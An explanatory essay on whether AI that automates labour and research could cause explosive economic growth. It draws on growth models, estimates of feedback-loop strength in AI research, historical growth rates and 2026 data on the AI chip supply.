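*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes AI that does people's jobs as artificial labor. Companies can own it and make more of it, as they can with capital. Economists call an input accumulable if reinvesting output can increase it. Labor isn't accumulable today, but AI that could do every job would make it so.

Output would then be proportional to capital, so that Y = A × K, apart from a human contribution that soon becomes too small to matter. The growth rate is the savings rate times the output from each unit of capital, minus the share that wears out. With 30 percent saved and 10 percent wearing out, the earlier example and a more productive one compare like this:

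| Yearly output per $100 of machines | Reinvested | Worn out | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $15 | $10 | 5% | 14 years |
| $150 | $45 | $10 | 35% | 2.3 years |

In both cases growth continues without any improvement in technology, because each new machine adds as much output as the last. But growth is explosive only with the more productive machines, which make enough to pay for themselves in eight months. American capital, which Erdil and Besiroglu value at $70 trillion, produces only about $40 of output a year per $100, even with people working alongside it. For full automation to bring explosive growth, machines would therefore have to be much cheaper or more productive than today's.

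Land is harder to copy than an AI workforce. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider an economy where land and other natural resources earn 5 percent of income and machines earn the rest. Growth settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, the economy would grow by about 20 percent a year. This assumes that companies can keep finding ways to use less land for each unit of output. If they couldn't, growth would eventually stop, though Trammell and Korinek don't expect the economy to reach that limit in the foreseeable future.

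### When machines also do research

If technology improves too, growth accelerates. Suppose the $100 of machines that produce $50 become 3 percent more productive each year. Growth then rises from 5 percent to 30 percent in about 33 years, or in about ten years if the machines improve by 10 percent a year.

If agents did research, this improvement would depend on the size of the economy. More output would pay for more agents, which would find better technology, and each agent would then produce more. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so a second factory needs its own machines and workers but can use the same chip design as the first. An economy can therefore double its output by copying everything it has, and any new ideas raise output further.

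To estimate how much further, Erdil and Besiroglu use a study of American productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which accounts for ideas getting harder to find. It implies that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 percent, an elasticity of 0.32. If machines do all the work and all the research, doubling the number of machines raises output 2.5-fold. Growth speeds up because output increases by a larger factor than the number of machines. Today, when only capital can be accumulated, the same calculation gives a 1.6-fold increase, and growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

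The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that such models are very sensitive to their assumptions. In the simplest version, which leaves out research, growth stays steady only if output rises exactly in proportion to capital. If output responds slightly less, growth eventually stops, and if it responds slightly more, output heads to infinity. Adding research makes the result less fragile. If research contributes an elasticity of 0.32, growth accelerates as long as the elasticity of output to capital is above 0.68. Most models of steady growth are just as sensitive. Davidson points out that they need some number to take an exact value, and often give no reason why it should.

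But the 0.32 is uncertain. It comes from decades in which research effort grew by a few percent a year, and the Foundation for American Innovation expects it to fall toward zero if AI researchers multiply without limit. The foundation also argues that research spreads across more products as an economy grows. A better way to make pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers, so a pizza company could gain from its own discoveries without speeding up the whole economy. This objection seems strongest for small product improvements and weaker for chips or software, which almost every industry uses.

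The research loop needs a growing number of agents to keep going. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that efficiency gains provide this growth by letting the same chips run more AI researchers. A more capable model can do better research, but if the number of agents stays fixed, research gets harder faster than their added capability can offset.

In some models, output becomes infinite on a particular date. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches this result even though production requires both machines and people at any given level of automation. In its model, machines take over more tasks as the economy collects more data and capital, until labor hardly matters. Such a model, like the equation for loop strength, can at most describe the years before some limit takes effect.

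### A workforce that grows faster than people can

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three drivers of rapid growth. The first is increasing returns, in which doubling every input more than doubles output. Another is the speed at which companies could add AI workers, which might be enough for rapid growth even if technology did not improve.

One estimate bases the cost of an AI worker on the computing power of a human brain, which might be about 10^15 operations a second. At the chip prices used, each worker cost about $15,000. In a model that ignores wear and tear, an economy that saves 20 percent of its output and builds workers at this price grows by about 30 percent a year. If the brain needs ten times as much compute, each worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The estimate leaves out the robots that physical work would require. Cheaper chips and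 better software could reduce the cost of each worker.

A more direct method is to divide the number of tokens that AI systems produce by the number they need to do a person's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025, estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so by that measure OpenAI had about 80 million digital workers. But its GPT-5 model used 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of programming, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers.

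Epoch AI combined these methods and estimated 7 million for OpenAI, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Its calculation based on the brain gave only about 100,000. These figures apply only to tasks the models could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

The growth rate of the AI workforce is easier to estimate than its size. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines records of chip sales with an index of how well each type of chip runs agents. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index measures how many requests a chip can serve at once, assuming that each agent has 262,000 tokens of stored text and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. On this measure, all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 could run 4.6 times as many agents as those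 sold by a year earlier (90 percent range 4.2 to 5.1). At that rate, capacity doubles every five and a half months, while the world's human workforce grows by about 1 percent a year.

The estimate covers what the hardware could do, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 chips reached only about half the calculated speed. The growth rate may also have been unusually high, because a GB300 can run about eight times as many agents as the older H200, while moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips should bring a gain of only 2.2 times. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, put the growth in inference capacity at more than threefold a year.

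Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate the potential size of the AI workforce from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, from 2025 through 2027. They calculated how many GB300 chips that memory could supply and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models at the same time, or billions using efficient open ones. Because agents can work around the clock, 100 million of them would work as many hours as 420 million full-time employees.

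That would be a large addition to a world workforce of about 3.5 billion if agents could do the same jobs. The rapid growth in capacity shows that companies can expand an AI workforce quickly while investors supply the money, but the agents don't yet produce enough to pay for this growth themselves.

More workers also don't necessarily raise output per person. If the population and the number of factories both double, average income stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that people might not want 20 times as much of what they already have, but point out that incomes vary widely even within rich countries. If the resources were available, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output many times without new inventions.

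### A burst of automation

The remaining driver is a one-time rise in output fast enough to count as explosive growth. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, AI takes over 90 percent of tasks, people move to the other 10 percent, and output eventually rises 100-fold. If that rise takes 15 years, growth averages 36 percent a year, but if it takes 40 years, growth averages 12 percent. The example assumes almost unlimited machine labor, and the gain would be much smaller if the automated tasks were of little use without the human ones.

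Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth. They think it unlikely that regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI or errors in economic statistics would prevent it. They think it very unlikely that harder research, a preference for human-made goods, the record of past technologies or the limits of physics would do so.

Nine unlikely obstacles can still add up to a large risk. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance of avoiding them all would be only 39 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true risk is smaller because the obstacles are related. If AI is good enough at solving problems to get around one, it can probably get around others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not once AI can do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20 percent would be unreasonably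 low. These probabilities are judgments about the evidence, not outputs of their models.

### When more output meant more people

A similar loop may have operated for most of human history, with people in place of AI agents. When food was scarce, higher output allowed more children to survive. The larger population had more ideas about farming and toolmaking, and the better ideas raised output again. Labor and technology could therefore both accumulate as output grew.

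Davidson describes a test of this theory that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Kremer compared five regions that had little or no contact with one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as the theory predicts. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120. But Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which could explain both its large population and its technology.

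In 2020, the researcher David Roodman fitted a mathematical model of the loop to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. In his data, annual growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the next about 500. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent around 2043, the model's median date.

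But around 1880, families in industrial countries began to have fewer children as they got richer. Higher output then brought better schooling and higher incomes, but not many more workers. Income per person in the most advanced economies has since grown by about 2 percent a year. World growth since 1960 has been slower than Roodman's model predicts.

Davidson thinks falling birth rates are a better explanation than increasingly difficult research for why economic growth stopped accelerating. In the growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept rising with output, even though ideas were getting harder to find. AI workers could restore this link between output and the number of workers, since an economy that produced more could build more of them. The explanation remains uncertain because there has been only one such change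 to test growth models against.

### How fast have whole economies grown?

The British economy grew slowly during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole put its growth at about 3 percent a year in the early nineteenth century, and later researchers reduced this to about 2. The population was growing by more than 1 percent a year, so output per person rose very slowly. Much faster growth came in the twentieth century, in countries that started out poor, as a comparison with Crafts' estimates for Britain shows:

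| Economy | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1760–80 | 0.6% |
| Britain | 1780–1831 | 1.7% |
| Japan | mid-1950s to 1973 | about 9% |
| China | 1979–2018 | 9.5% |

At China's average rate, an economy becomes almost 38 times as large in 40 years. But Japan and China could import machines and copy methods that other countries had taken generations to develop. They could also move people from low-productivity farms into factories. These gains shrink as a country catches up, and Japan's growth slowed sharply after 1973. A country at the technological frontier has to invent new technology instead of copying it.

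Catch-up growth therefore shows that a large society can build factories, power stations and cities fast enough to grow by nearly 10 percent a year for decades, but not that researchers can make discoveries at that speed. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth has reached about 15 percent in single years, so explosive growth would require twice the fastest pace on record, with AI to help with the construction.

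### Does the past make explosive growth plausible?

The long acceleration in economic growth is much more certain overall than in its details. If the world economy had grown by just 1 percent a year for the past 2,000 years, its total output at the beginning would have been less than $300,000 in today's money, so growth must have been far slower for most of that time. But researchers have to infer world output in 5000 BCE from rough estimates of population and living standards. They can't tell from such old data whether growth rose smoothly, as the population loop implies, or in a few jumps.

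Davidson reports that most research on very long-run growth favors some kind of jump around the Industrial Revolution. One theory is that new technology allowed people to move out of farming, where limited land held back output. Others emphasize better institutions. Growth rose faster at that time than Roodman's own model predicted, which supports these theories. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described history as a sequence of hunting, farming and industrial eras, each with a steady growth rate much faster than the one before.

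If growth rose in jumps, it could jump again, and Davidson argues that anyone who rules this out needs to explain why the jumps have ended. This is a fair reply, but it leaves a much weaker historical case for AI. A smooth loop between output, labor and ideas gives a specific reason to expect AI workers to speed up growth, whereas we can't tell from past jumps alone what would cause the next one or when it would happen.

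Growth of 30 percent a year also has no precedent. Davidson replies that the same was true of 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent in 1900, so people who relied on past experience would have been wrong both times. The economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated this point in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). Their threshold was growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy noted that at 20 percent a year, income per person would rise as much in ten years as it otherwise would in about 90.

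Besiroglu argued that farming and industry had each brought accelerations of roughly this size, and that East Asia had shown that double-digit growth was possible. Clancy accepted that this made another acceleration conceivable, but noted that American income per person had kept growing by about 2 percent a year while electricity, chemistry and computers transformed daily life. He also doubted that economic models could predict so far outside the conditions they were built to explain.

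Clancy mainly argued that machines have been taking over human tasks for a century without speeding up growth. Suppose they take over 1 percent of tasks each year, the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and innovation gets 1 percent harder. The extra workers offset the extra difficulty, and growth stays the same. Growth would speed up only if automation became much faster or covered every task.

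Besiroglu agreed, and expected AI to do one or both. Earlier machines did narrow jobs, and engineers had to design each one and reorganize the work around it. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and companies could improve it by spending more on compute. Clancy expected many small obstacles to slow this down, such as licensing rules, clinical trials and crops that need time to grow. Besiroglu thought AI could shorten many of these delays, for example by testing hundreds of rocket designs at once.

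Even assuming AI could do most or all human tasks, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent, while Besiroglu put it at 65 percent. Davidson put it at more than one in three for similar AI. Besiroglu explains well why copying workers would differ from inventing another machine for workers to use. But the argument depends on AI taking over nearly all the work within a few decades, and we can't tell from the historical record whether it will.

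## How strong would the loops have to be, and how strong are they now?

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues find that growth could speed up if AI took over about 13 percent of tasks in every part of the economy, including research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that in today's AI industry, the loop inside AI research is still too weak to keep accelerating unless outside inputs also grow.

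### Where the 13 percent comes from

The growth model in Davidson and colleagues' paper has four activities. One produces goods and services. The other three are research on software, research on hardware (mainly chips) and general research, which covers everything else. Better software and chips let AI do more work in all four. General research makes the whole economy more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines. Growth accelerates if

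fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA / (1 − a) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: fY in production, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in general research. Each r is a return to research, the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. As before, a is the response of output to capital, so 1 − a is labor's share of income.

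The terms come from tracing the effects of a 1 percent increase in the AI workforce, which is treated as the number of machines times the quality of their chips times the quality of their software. Research effort on software rises by fS percent, and software eventually improves by fS × rS percent. Chips likewise improve by fH × rH percent. In production, the extra AI labor raises output, and in time the number of machines, by fY percent. General research raises productivity by fA × rA percent. A more productive economy also buys more machines, which raise output again, and dividing by labor's share accounts for those further rounds.

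The four terms add up to the percentage by which the AI workforce grows in response to an initial 1 percent increase. This sum is the total loop strength, and the threshold is again one.

Davidson and colleagues use a return of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research, with a labor share of 0.6. The next table shows how much each activity adds to the total.

| Activity | If AI does all of it | If AI does 13.3 percent of it |
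|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 0.13 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.66 |
| General research | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Total | 7.53 | 1.00 |

If AI does the same share f of every activity, the total is 7.53 × f, which exceeds one when f is above 13.3 percent (1 ÷ 7.53).

Machines took over far more than 13 percent of human tasks in the past two centuries without setting off this kind of growth. But a machine like the power loom doesn't get faster when algorithms improve. The loop requires machines that become more productive whenever software or chips improve, and that then help improve software and chips.

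Growth takes years to become explosive after the total passes one. In the simulations, an economy where AI takes over 15 percent of all tasks reaches a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time, after about 16 years. With 20 percent, it takes about nine years. If AI takes over all of software research and only 5 percent of everything else, it takes about six.

That last case is the fastest even though its total is only 1.33, compared with 1.51 when AI does 20 percent of everything. The total shows whether growth will speed up, but the date also depends on the starting growth rate, and software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy.

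### How solid is the threshold?

Hardware research contributes two thirds of the total at the threshold, so the 13 percent figure depends heavily on its return of 5. The threshold would be 20 percent with a return of 2.5 and 28 percent with a return of 1.

The returns are estimated from past data, and chip research may not yield as much as it did while engineers could keep shrinking transistors. Davidson and colleagues examined this in a 2025 note for the research group Forethought, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They also started from a return of about 5, then cut it to 3 because AI would replace only the thinking in chip research, which they put at 60 percent of the inputs. They roughly doubled that to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models. They then lowered it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and a little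 further because many experts think current chip designs are approaching physical limits. Each step is a rough guess, but a return of 4 would raise the threshold only to about 15 percent.

The dates are less reliable than the threshold. In the simulations, AI takes over its share of tasks in one sudden step. Real companies adopt it gradually, so it is unclear when the 16 years would start, and growth could take off sooner if automation kept spreading after the first step. The simulated economies also invest at rates that Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. The threshold doesn't depend on the investment rate, so lower investment would delay the acceleration without preventing it. The baseline also leaves out bottlenecks, but they find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

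### Which loops could accelerate by themselves?

The Forethought note estimates, for each of three feedback loops, the probability that progress would accelerate once AI does all the work of improving AI. The three are a software loop, a chip technology loop in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop in which AI and robots build more factories and chips.

| Loop | Probability by itself | Probability together with the loops above it |
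|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% |

The software loop is the hardest to judge because its estimated returns fall on both sides of the threshold of one. Past efficiency gains imply a return of about 0.8 in computer chess, 1.1 in linear programming (a method for planning problems) and 1.4 in training image recognition systems. These figures count only savings in compute. Accounting for new AI capabilities and for limited compute to run experiments gives a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

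Chip production gets the highest probability, even though its return is probably only a little above one. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so a small improvement in robot design is enough to make the loop accelerate, unless raw materials get much harder to extract. The return for chip technology is higher but less certain to last.

The returns add up, so a combination of loops is more likely to accelerate than any one of them. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be about 83 percent for the first two and 97 percent for all three. Davidson and colleagues give lower figures, which makes sense because the loops share weaknesses. For instance, if more intelligence doesn't help much with research, all three loops are weaker.

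These probabilities are judgments from March 2025, and they leave out regulation and other ways people might slow AI down. They also don't cover when AI will be able to do all the work.

### The 15 percent test

Cunningham and colleagues tested a smaller loop that already exists, in which AI helps researchers find better algorithms and those algorithms make AI more capable. They assumed a fixed amount of training compute, so that any acceleration would have to come from the loop itself.

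To measure capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. One point is a small step: Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Acceleration requires that

return to research × research gain per point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort behind it. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so reaching a given level of ability takes about a third as much training compute as it did a year earlier. Research staff and compute for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

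The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. A model trained with 1 percent more compute scores about 0.065 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

The research gain per point must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes research 15.4 percent more productive. With a return of 1, algorithms become 15.4 percent more efficient, which adds 15.4 × 0.065 points, or one point, to the next model's score. Each one-point gain then leads to another. With a smaller research gain, each round adds less than the last.

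They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. The estimate starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the first version of the coding agent Claude Code, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4).

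This corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.56, which is too weak for the loop to accelerate by itself. But by the multiplier from the section on learning curves, the loop would eventually make AI progress about 2.3 times as fast as outside inputs alone would.

The gain per point has probably risen over time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. The gain from the latest few points could therefore be higher than the average over all 16.

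### What the 9 percent rests on

The fourfold gain is the weakest input. It comes from engineers' own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The engineers were also describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. In a separate survey of technical workers, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, from which Thomas Kwa, in one of METR's *Notes*, argues that coding agents had plausibly more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models.)

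Engineers who become more productive still need compute for experiments. If staff account for a third of research costs, as one estimate for training AI models suggests, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold. That would reduce the 9 percent to 3 percent.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of this growth, which would give the following thresholds if everything else stayed the same.

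| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the estimates may understate how fast research effort is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than assumed and efficiency isn't, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. No AI company publishes what it spends on running AI for its own research, so outsiders can't correct the estimates.

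The 6.5 could be wrong too. Some evidence suggests that better algorithms help large models more than small ones. If so, part of the past gain depended on steadily growing compute, and a loop running on a fixed number of chips would be weaker than the formula implies. I therefore think the data from 2025 and early 2026 probably put the loop below the threshold, but that conclusion isn't secure.

### Has AI research sped up since?

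The best direct measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on staff and compute, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

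METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

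If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speedup, it raised the pace of progress about 1.7-fold. The multiplier formula then gives a loop strength of about 0.4, reasonably close to the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Both rough estimates are well below one. However, the formula assumes that progress has settled at its new pace. With a loop stronger than one, the pace would also double at some point as it kept rising, so a single year of faster progress can't rule out such a loop.

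Employees reported much larger gains in interviews and informal polls. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' arithmetic, a doubling of research productivity passes the 15 percent test if the newer model scores less than 4.5 points higher. But if staff time is only a third of research effort, a 12-fold gain raises the total about 2.3-fold, which is closer to the measured speedup.

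Other researchers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much," according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

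Reasoning models are a rival explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that these models, which arrived in 2024, drove an acceleration on three of four measures of ability. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speedup appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same one-time boost a year later. METR's attribution to AI deserves some weight because METR saw non-public internal evidence, but the public scores fit both explanations.

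### What the fall in pretraining loss adds

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that seem to show an even sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in unseen text, before it is trained to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major mathematical results. At those losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37, 40, and 47 percent, respectively.

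In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The steeper line is weak evidence for a stronger loop. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, which would explain both the flat stretch and the sudden drop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly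 changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable.

That improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practice tasks and receive rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage at all. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls is therefore not a sevenfold change in the speed of AI progress.

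OpenAI thinks the loop could soon get stronger in pretraining. It says many discoveries in quick succession are conceivable there as early as 2027, because AI's results in mathematics arrived just as suddenly.

### Agents working alone

Most of the speedup so far comes from people using AI. If agents could do the research alone, companies could multiply their research effort by running more agents. In July 2026, METR tested whether agents could do this kind of research alone, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 records.

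The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent roughly $2,500 worth of time on each additional 1 percent of speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on it by about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The agents found improvements more cheaply than people at first, but their returns fell quickly, and after at most $3,300 of spending, human labor was more cost-effective.

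Spending more on agents therefore produced little extra research in this test. The result may understate what current agents can do, because the record was already highly optimized, which made further gains hard for anyone, and because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released considerably stronger models. METR (2026) also warns that easier tests can overstate agents' abilities, because agents may solve textbook problems well without being able to improve the most advanced AI systems.

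### AI research could accelerate without the economy

To speed up AI research, AI has to be good at that research, but not at nursing, selling insurance or managing a building site. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Their condition for accelerating research includes only narrow capabilities.

For the economy to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving broad capabilities. Suppose one doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises these capabilities by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, and the one after that by 2 percent. AI companies could then double efficiency faster and faster while their models became only slightly more useful to, say, a hospital.

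This could happen because some work is much easier to check than other work. An AI agent can time a new training method on a computer and see within minutes whether it worked. A hospital may need years to find out whether reorganizing its wards helped, so an agent would have fewer results to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, and expect it to reach mathematics and programming as well as AI research. The acceleration might later spread to work that is harder to check if, for example, an AI system searching for better algorithms found one that learns from very few examples.

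Evidence from ordinary businesses is so far consistent with a narrow acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, uses data from OpenAI and Google to show that even inside AI companies, AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than in standard tests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could finish with 80 percent reliability also grew far more slowly than the test results would predict. Some of this work was AI research, so the gap is also a reason to doubt that rising test scores strengthen the narrow loop as much as they appear to.

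### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Davidson and colleagues calculate what would happen if AI did 13 percent of the work everywhere, but they don't claim that it does so now. Cunningham and colleagues measure how strong the loops are now. Their calculation leaves out better chips and the investment that a larger economy could pay for, because those loops are slower.

The two papers agree fairly well about software. In the growth model, software research with a return of 1 adds fS to the total, so the software loop reaches the dividing line only when AI does all the research. People still direct most AI research, so a strength of around half is about what the model would predict for 2026.

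If the software loop supplies 0.56, the other three terms have to supply the remaining 0.44, which would require AI to do about 7 percent of production, hardware research and general research. If the gain per point is only 3 percent, software supplies about 0.19, and the share needed in those three areas rises to about 12 percent. These figures are approximate because they combine two models that define automation differently.

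More than three quarters of that remaining contribution would come from hardware research, and neither paper measures how much of that research AI does today. New chip designs also take years to reach data centers in large numbers, so the total could pass one well before anyone saw the effect in economic growth.

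## Could shortages of chips, memory and electricity stop the loop?

More demand for AI leads to more working agents only if someone can supply the chips to run them. Otherwise, the balancing loop takes over, and customers bid up the price of existing chips until some bidders drop out.

Most markets fall between a fixed supply and an unlimited one. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price rises by 1 percent. With demand written as A × p^(−ε), as before, doubling A multiplies the price by 2^(1/(ε + s)) and the quantity sold by 2^(s/(ε + s)). For a demand elasticity of 1.1, this gives:

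| Supply elasticity | Price | Quantity sold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 times | unchanged |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| unlimited | unchanged | 2 times |

Over a few weeks, the chip market is close to the top row of the table, because factories can't expand that fast. As factories expand, the market moves toward the lower rows.

### Rents for old chips

Older AI chips became more expensive to rent in 2026, although chips normally lose value as newer ones do the same work more cheaply. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to September 7. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips were renting old ones instead. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the increase since January at 35 percent for the H100 and 160 percent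 for the newer H200. The six-year-old A100 also cost more than at the start of the year. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, made these figures public.

Measures of chip rents differ. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The shortage may have begun to ease. IBTimes UK's *Actually Online Right Now* reports that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell by 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall for many contracts. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX was still seeing steep rent increases for large, well-connected blocks of chips, and decreases only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000.

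Chip rents can rise while tokens get cheaper. Nvidia told investors in November that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May, and that some customers were renewing contracts for H100-generation chips at up to twice the original rent, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. If better software lets a chip produce three times as many tokens and each sells for 60 percent less, the chip earns 20 percent more per hour.

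### From the chip factory to the power station

**Chip fabrication.** The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Part of this growth comes from better chips rather than more of them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that the world's computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year, the result of 1.65-fold growth in production multiplied by a 1.35-fold improvement in chips.

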